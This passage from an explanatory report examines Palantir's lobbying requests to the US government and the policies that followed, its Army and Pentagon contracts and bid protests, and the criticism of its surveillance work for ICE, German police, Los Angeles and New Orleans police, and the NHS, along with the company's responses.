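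He also proposed letting start-ups sell to the government using security approvals that established firms already hold, which could save a small company a great deal of time and money. Palantir sells this service too, as FedStart.

Sankar broadened the case in "The Defense Reformation", 18 theses published in October 2024 and modelled on Martin Luther's. He blamed the Pentagon's position as the only buyer of most weapons, which lets officials plan centrally and protects them from their own mistakes. Mergers after the Cold War had left a handful of large suppliers that worked mainly for the government, often under contracts that covered their costs plus a profit. Sankar wanted rival offices inside the Pentagon to work on the same problem, as the armed services did with ballistic missiles in the 1950s. Such competition means paying for some programmes that lose. It is also hard to reconcile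 with adopting one company's system across all the armed forces, as has happened with Maven.

### The 2025 requests and what became of them

Palantir compiled its requests in March 2025, when the Trump administration was inviting comments on a national AI plan (Palantir, 2025). The administration received more than 10,000 submissions and published its AI Action Plan in July. Many other companies wanted similar changes, and some of those changes were already under way, so Palantir did not necessarily cause a later rule that matches one of its requests.

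Government policy came closest to Palantir's requests on commercial purchasing. The company asked agencies to treat custom development as a rare exception, and to review planned and current projects for compliance with the 1994 law. An executive order of April 2025 required agencies to review their open solicitations in much the same way, and to seek approval, with written reasons, before buying anything non-commercial. Another order that month directed the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid many of the usual purchasing rules. Defense Secretary Hegseth had already made these agreements a default route for buying software, nine days before Palantir sent its letter. In December 2025, Congress passed parts of the FoRGED Act, a purchasing reform bill that Palantir had praised, as part of the annual defence law.

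Palantir also wanted faster security approval. A government system normally needs an "authority to operate", a formal decision that its security is good enough, and one agency often repeats checks that another has already made. The letter proposed automated testing and having agencies accept each other's security reviews. The Action Plan did little about this, but the office that approves cloud services for civilian agencies began moving to automated checks in 2025, and the Pentagon started a similar effort for software. A Pentagon AI strategy of January 2026 went further by setting up a board that could waive internal requirements.

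Palantir asked for every agency to spend at least 1% of its budget on AI, but the Action Plan set no such target. A uniform percentage makes little sense for agencies that mostly pass money on. The Social Security Administration pays out more than $1 trillion a year in benefits, so 1% of its whole budget would be over $10 billion, close to what it spends on its own operations. Palantir did not say whether benefits should count as part of an agency's budget.

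Palantir had also proposed requiring every agency to finish a flagship AI project within nine months, but the plan did not include this. The closest measures came later, and each covered only one department. In November 2025 President Trump gave the Energy Department 270 days to demonstrate a platform for AI-assisted science, and the Pentagon's January strategy named seven priority projects. A nine-month deadline can force an agency to begin, but it also favours projects that can be finished in that time, and therefore suppliers with a product ready to install.

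The letter asked for small teams of government experts to test suppliers' AI before release and monitor it afterwards. The Action Plan called for guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations, and for testbeds where developers could try out systems in realistic conditions, but it did not require a team in each agency. To protect privacy, Palantir asked for stricter access controls, collecting only the data needed, deleting data promptly, and recording where it came from. The plan included secure ways to work with restricted federal data but did not adopt this list. A White House budget office memo of April 2025 requires testing, monitoring and human oversight for high-impact civilian uses of AI, but it exempts national security systems, where Palantir has much of its government business.

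Palantir's last major request was for strict controls on exports of advanced chips to China, with software to detect smuggling through third countries. The Action Plan also called for strict controls, and suggested building location checks into the chips. The administration has been less consistent in practice. It let Nvidia resume sales of one restricted chip to China the month the plan came out, and approved sales of a stronger one that December. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it tightened the rules in November 2026 on overseas data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. Effective controls would weaken Karp's case for haste, because the United States would have more time for testing if China developed AI more slowly.

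The letter does not mention catastrophic risks from advanced models or limits on autonomous weapons, a subject on which Palantir had given evidence to a British House of Lords committee in 2023. The Action Plan did address catastrophic risks, calling for the government to evaluate leading models for their potential to help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Critics still considered the plan reckless. The Nation (2025) called it another "Oppenheimer moment", meaning a decision to release a powerful technology without knowing the consequences or having rigorous safeguards.

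## What do critics object to in Palantir's role in government, and how does it answer?

Most of Palantir's policy requests would lead governments to buy more software from companies like Palantir. Critics worry that the US military is coming to depend on a single supplier, and that Palantir's software gives police and immigration officers too much power over the people in their records.

### The Army's $10 billion agreement

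On 31 July 2025 the US Army merged 75 contracts involving Palantir's software into one enterprise agreement. The Army and other Pentagon agencies can use it to buy up to $10 billion of products over as long as ten years, according to the U.S. Army (2025). Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak* called this the company's largest known contract ceiling. The Army is not obliged to spend that much.

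Army officials defended the deal mainly on price. Different offices had been buying the same software on different terms, sometimes through resellers that added their own fees. Now discounts grow with volume, and an office that needs 50 licences can buy 50 instead of buying 100 in case it needs them later. Danielle Moyer, a senior Army contracting official, said that rivals could still compete for new programmes and that once the Army has met a minimum purchase, "you don't ever have to use that contract again" (DefenseScoop's *Army plans big shakeup in software buying practices*).

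By March 2026 the Army had replaced 118 older contracts with 14 enterprise contracts with various suppliers, which it estimated could save up to $5.3 billion. Palantir's agreement seems to have replaced 75 of the 118. *Smarter Acquisition* (Lynch, 2026) explains that orders beyond the work in the original contracts remain open to competition. An office can also order without competition if it gets a sole-source justification approved, so the agreement speeds up both competitive and sole-source orders.

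The Army is probably right about the paperwork and the discounts, but leaving Palantir would be harder than it looks from the contract. After several years, an office has mapped its data to Palantir's ontology, built applications on it and trained its staff to use them. A competitor would have to rebuild much of this. The New York Police Department had a similar problem when it replaced Palantir in 2017. BuzzFeed News reported that the department had its raw records but disagreed with Palantir over whether the company had to hand over the analysis built on them in a form the new system could read.

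### The "Funding Palantir" memo

On 4 August 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a one-page memo titled "Funding Palantir". It directed officials to provide up to $243.9 million for the company's services through March 2027, or about $1 million a day, and to look for ways to continue the funding through 2028. Feinberg wrote that Palantir was helping the Pentagon and its main contractors understand delays in producing munitions. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*, Feinberg did not name the products or say which budgets would pay for them.

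US agencies may buy without competition if they document a good reason, such as urgency or the lack of any other capable supplier. Feinberg gave none in the memo, as Defense One noted in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the memo was "standard practice" and that the department regularly issued similar ones for other companies, but declined to name any. The memo is an instruction to find money, so the contracts that follow could still include a justification.

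About half of Palantir's $3.2 billion in federal contract obligations since 2024 was awarded without competition, according to data cited by Defense One. The Pentagon also buys through "commercial solutions openings," a newer, simplified procedure meant partly to attract new suppliers. Palantir took 40% of the unclassified spending through these openings in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026), but that amounted to only $27 million, most of it from a single award.

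### A security warning

Depending on a few suppliers is a bigger problem if their products have serious flaws. In 2025 Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, won a $100 million Army contract for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control, a system that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril's partners included Palantir and Microsoft. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk".

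"We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to assess. Chiulli blamed "a rush to get capabilities into the system", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

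Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already fixed the problems. Palantir said no vulnerabilities were found in its own platform (BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025)). Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the company had fixed the prototype by turning on features its software already had, and he accused whoever leaked the memo of bad faith (Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025)).

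Even if Palantir's answer is true, the Army could still have a problem, because an intruder can exploit the weakest part of a combined system. But the memo described an early prototype, and it shows that the Army's own reviewers were looking for faults. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the system's shared data layer, which includes Palantir's Foundry. Officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application now goes through code scans and technical reviews before it enters the system.

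### When Palantir is the one shut out

Palantir objects when agencies plan to buy elsewhere without considering its products. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wanted to continue a data-analysis project called Prometheus with the small business that had started it. Palantir protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears disputes over federal contracts. Palantir cited the law on competition and the preference for commercial products that it had used against the Army in 2016, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir challenges DIA's sole-source contract plan* (2025). The GAO dismissed the protest after the DIA agreed to take corrective action.

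Two more disputes with the DIA followed in 2026. In May Palantir argued that the agency was wasting money by building MARS from scratch to replace a Cold War-era intelligence system. The DIA responded in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* that MARS already consisted mainly of commercial software. The two sides disagreed partly over what counts as buying commercial software, since an agency can buy many commercial components and connect them itself or buy one finished product that does most of what it needs.

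On 20 July Palantir protested the Defense Intelligence Agency's plan to commission ASTRA, an AI system for intelligence analysts. The agency withdrew the solicitation four days later to review its strategy, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push*. Palantir therefore stopped the purchase without winning a contract or a ruling that its product would meet the agency's needs.

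Palantir has been on the other side of the same argument. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports immigrants, received more than 50 responses when it researched the market for a new case-management system, then decided in 2025 to buy from Palantir without competition. A rival, Kaseware, protested, and the GAO dismissed the case that July (OrangeSlices' *Challengers Protest of DHS plans to sole source Investigative Case Management*). Palantir can consistently argue in all these cases that agencies should buy finished commercial products, but that is not a reason to favour one commercial supplier over another.

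### Political ties

Palantir spent about $5.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, according to the political-money tracker OpenSecrets. Thiel gave $1.25 million to support Trump's 2016 campaign and $15 million to a group backing the 2022 Senate campaign of J.D. Vance, who had worked at one of Thiel's investment firms. In 2025 the White House named Palantir as a donor to its new ballroom. Stephen Miller, who directs much of Trump's immigration policy, disclosed a stake in the company worth $100,000 to $250,000. In June 2025 the Army commissioned Sankar and three other technology executives as lieutenant colonels in Detachment 201, a reserve unit that advises it on technology. The Army said it would keep them away from projects that could benefit their companies.

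These ties give Palantir access to decision-makers, but nobody has shown that they produced a particular contract. The clearest documented route for influence is a Pentagon programme that brings business executives into purchasing. Two sources told DefenseScoop that the programme had influenced the Feinberg memo. Other evidence weighs against party politics as the explanation for Palantir's contracts. Palantir won its first large Maven contract under President Biden, Karp supported Kamala Harris in 2024, and the Army's chief information officer said work on the enterprise agreement began that November, before Trump took office.

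### Choosing whom to deport

ICE has used Palantir's case-management software since 2014. It lets an investigator search a person's immigration history, addresses, vehicles and known associates together. Palantir used to emphasise that it worked for ICE's criminal investigators and not for the officers who carry out deportations, but it now works for both. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, which helps officers decide whom to arrest, tracks people who leave the country on their own, and follows each case through to removal.

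In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported on another Palantir tool, ELITE. It puts possible deportation targets on a map, opens a file on each one, and scores how likely the person is to still live at the listed address. Some of the addresses came from the Department of Health and Human Services, whose programmes include Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Better records can prevent mistakes, for instance by showing that someone has become a citizen, but they can also make people afraid to give a clinic their address.

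ICE continues to expand its use of Palantir. In October 2026, it cancelled a competition worth $5 million to $10 million for the system that tracks visa screening and moved the work to Palantir's Foundry. According to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026), ICE gave no price, schedule or reason for selecting Palantir, and a 2022 audit of the records involved remained unresolved.

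### Is there a master list?

In March 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data. In May The New York Times reported that at least four agencies had adopted Foundry, including the departments of Homeland Security and Health and Human Services, and that Palantir had talked to the tax and social security agencies about its software. Democratic members of Congress then wrote to Karp, warning of a single searchable database of Americans' tax records and other personal information.

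Palantir denied it was building a master list of citizens. It said that it works for each agency under a separate contract, that each agency controls its own data, and that Palantir cannot combine one customer's records with another's for its own purposes.

Reporters established that agencies were sharing more personal data and that ICE officers used some of it through Palantir's tools. They did not establish that anyone had merged all federal records into one database, so the reporting supports Palantir on that narrow point. But if the software can fetch a person's health-programme address, visa file and vehicle registration in one search, an officer learns much the same from three databases as from one.

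### The German ruling

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on civil liberties campaigners' challenges to similar police data analysis laws in Hesse and Hamburg. Police in Hesse were using hessenDATA, a version of Palantir's Gotham, thousands of times a year to search and connect records held in separate police databases. Hamburg was not yet using such software.

The court held that they violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to decide how others use their data. It saw one intrusion in police using data for a purpose other than the one they had collected it for, and another in the analysis itself, which could produce new knowledge that no single record contained, such as a detailed profile of someone's contacts and habits. This could also affect witnesses and crime victims, whose details end up in police files too.

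The court objected to clauses that let police analyse data to prevent serious crimes without evidence of a sufficiently specific danger, and with almost no limits on the data or methods. It did not ban Palantir's software or automated analysis. The more an analysis could reveal, the stronger the reason police need. For the most intrusive kind, they need signs of a concrete threat to something as important as life or liberty. A state can set a lower threshold if it restricts what the software may search and how.

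The ruling voided Hamburg's clause at once and gave German legislators rules to follow. Hesse could keep using its own clause under tighter conditions until the end of September 2023, and passed a revised law that summer. Bavaria adopted a law for its Palantir system in 2024, which the Society for Civil Rights, a German campaign group, challenged in the Constitutional Court a year later. North Rhine-Westphalia also uses the software. Police in Baden-Württemberg signed a contract for it in March 2025, about eight months before the state parliament passed a law allowing them to use it.

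### Predictive policing and the NHS

New Orleans police used Palantir's software from 2012 to map connections between people and identify those likely to shoot someone or be shot. Palantir provided it for free, and several city council members learned of the arrangement only when The Verge reported on it in 2018. The city let the agreement lapse that year, and the council banned predictive policing in 2020.

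In Los Angeles, a police programme called LASER used Palantir's software to help compile lists of "chronic offenders". People received points for gang membership, violent crime and each recent police stop, so police attention could raise a person's score and lead to more attention. An inspector general's audit in 2019 found that nearly half of those listed had at most one arrest for violent crime. The department ended LASER that April but continued to use Palantir to search its records.

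The National Health Service in England uses Palantir's software to manage beds, operations and waiting lists. In November 2023 it chose a group led by Palantir to provide its Federated Data Platform, for up to £330 million over seven years. The British Medical Association, the main doctors' union, opposes the company's involvement and fears that it will discourage patients from sharing information. NHS England replies that health bodies control the data and that Palantir may use it only on their instructions. Hospitals are now using the platform, and the contract allows the NHS to reconsider the deal in 2027.

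### What the safeguards can and cannot do

Palantir gives much the same answer to all its critics on surveillance. It says that customers own their data, and that the software restricts what each user can see and logs what users do. A privacy and civil liberties team helps design these controls and advises on how to use them, and the company has consulted a council of outside experts since 2012. These measures do protect against some abuses. For example, if a police officer looks up a former partner, the software may block the record or log the search for a supervisor to find.

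Access controls offer much less protection when the customer's policy is the problem. The Los Angeles software could restrict access perfectly and still give people points for having been stopped by police. In August 2025 the US tax agency gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers, and in November a federal judge found that the disclosure was probably illegal. Limiting which ICE officers could see the addresses would not have made the disclosure lawful.

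Karp argues, more fundamentally, that elected governments should decide such questions, not software engineers. This is a reasonable position for a supplier, and few people would want Palantir to overrule a parliament. But the company does judge some policies for itself, and Karp said in 2017 that it would refuse to build a registry of Muslims. In May 2025, 13 former employees published a letter saying that Palantir's leaders had abandoned the company's founding principles by working with the Trump administration.

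Leaving the decision to governments also works better when someone outside the agency can enforce the limits. German campaigners could challenge a police law in court before Hamburg had begun using it. In the United States, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, dismissed almost all the staff of its civil rights office in March 2025. Even if an audit log records an improper search, someone independent has to read the log and have the authority to act on it.
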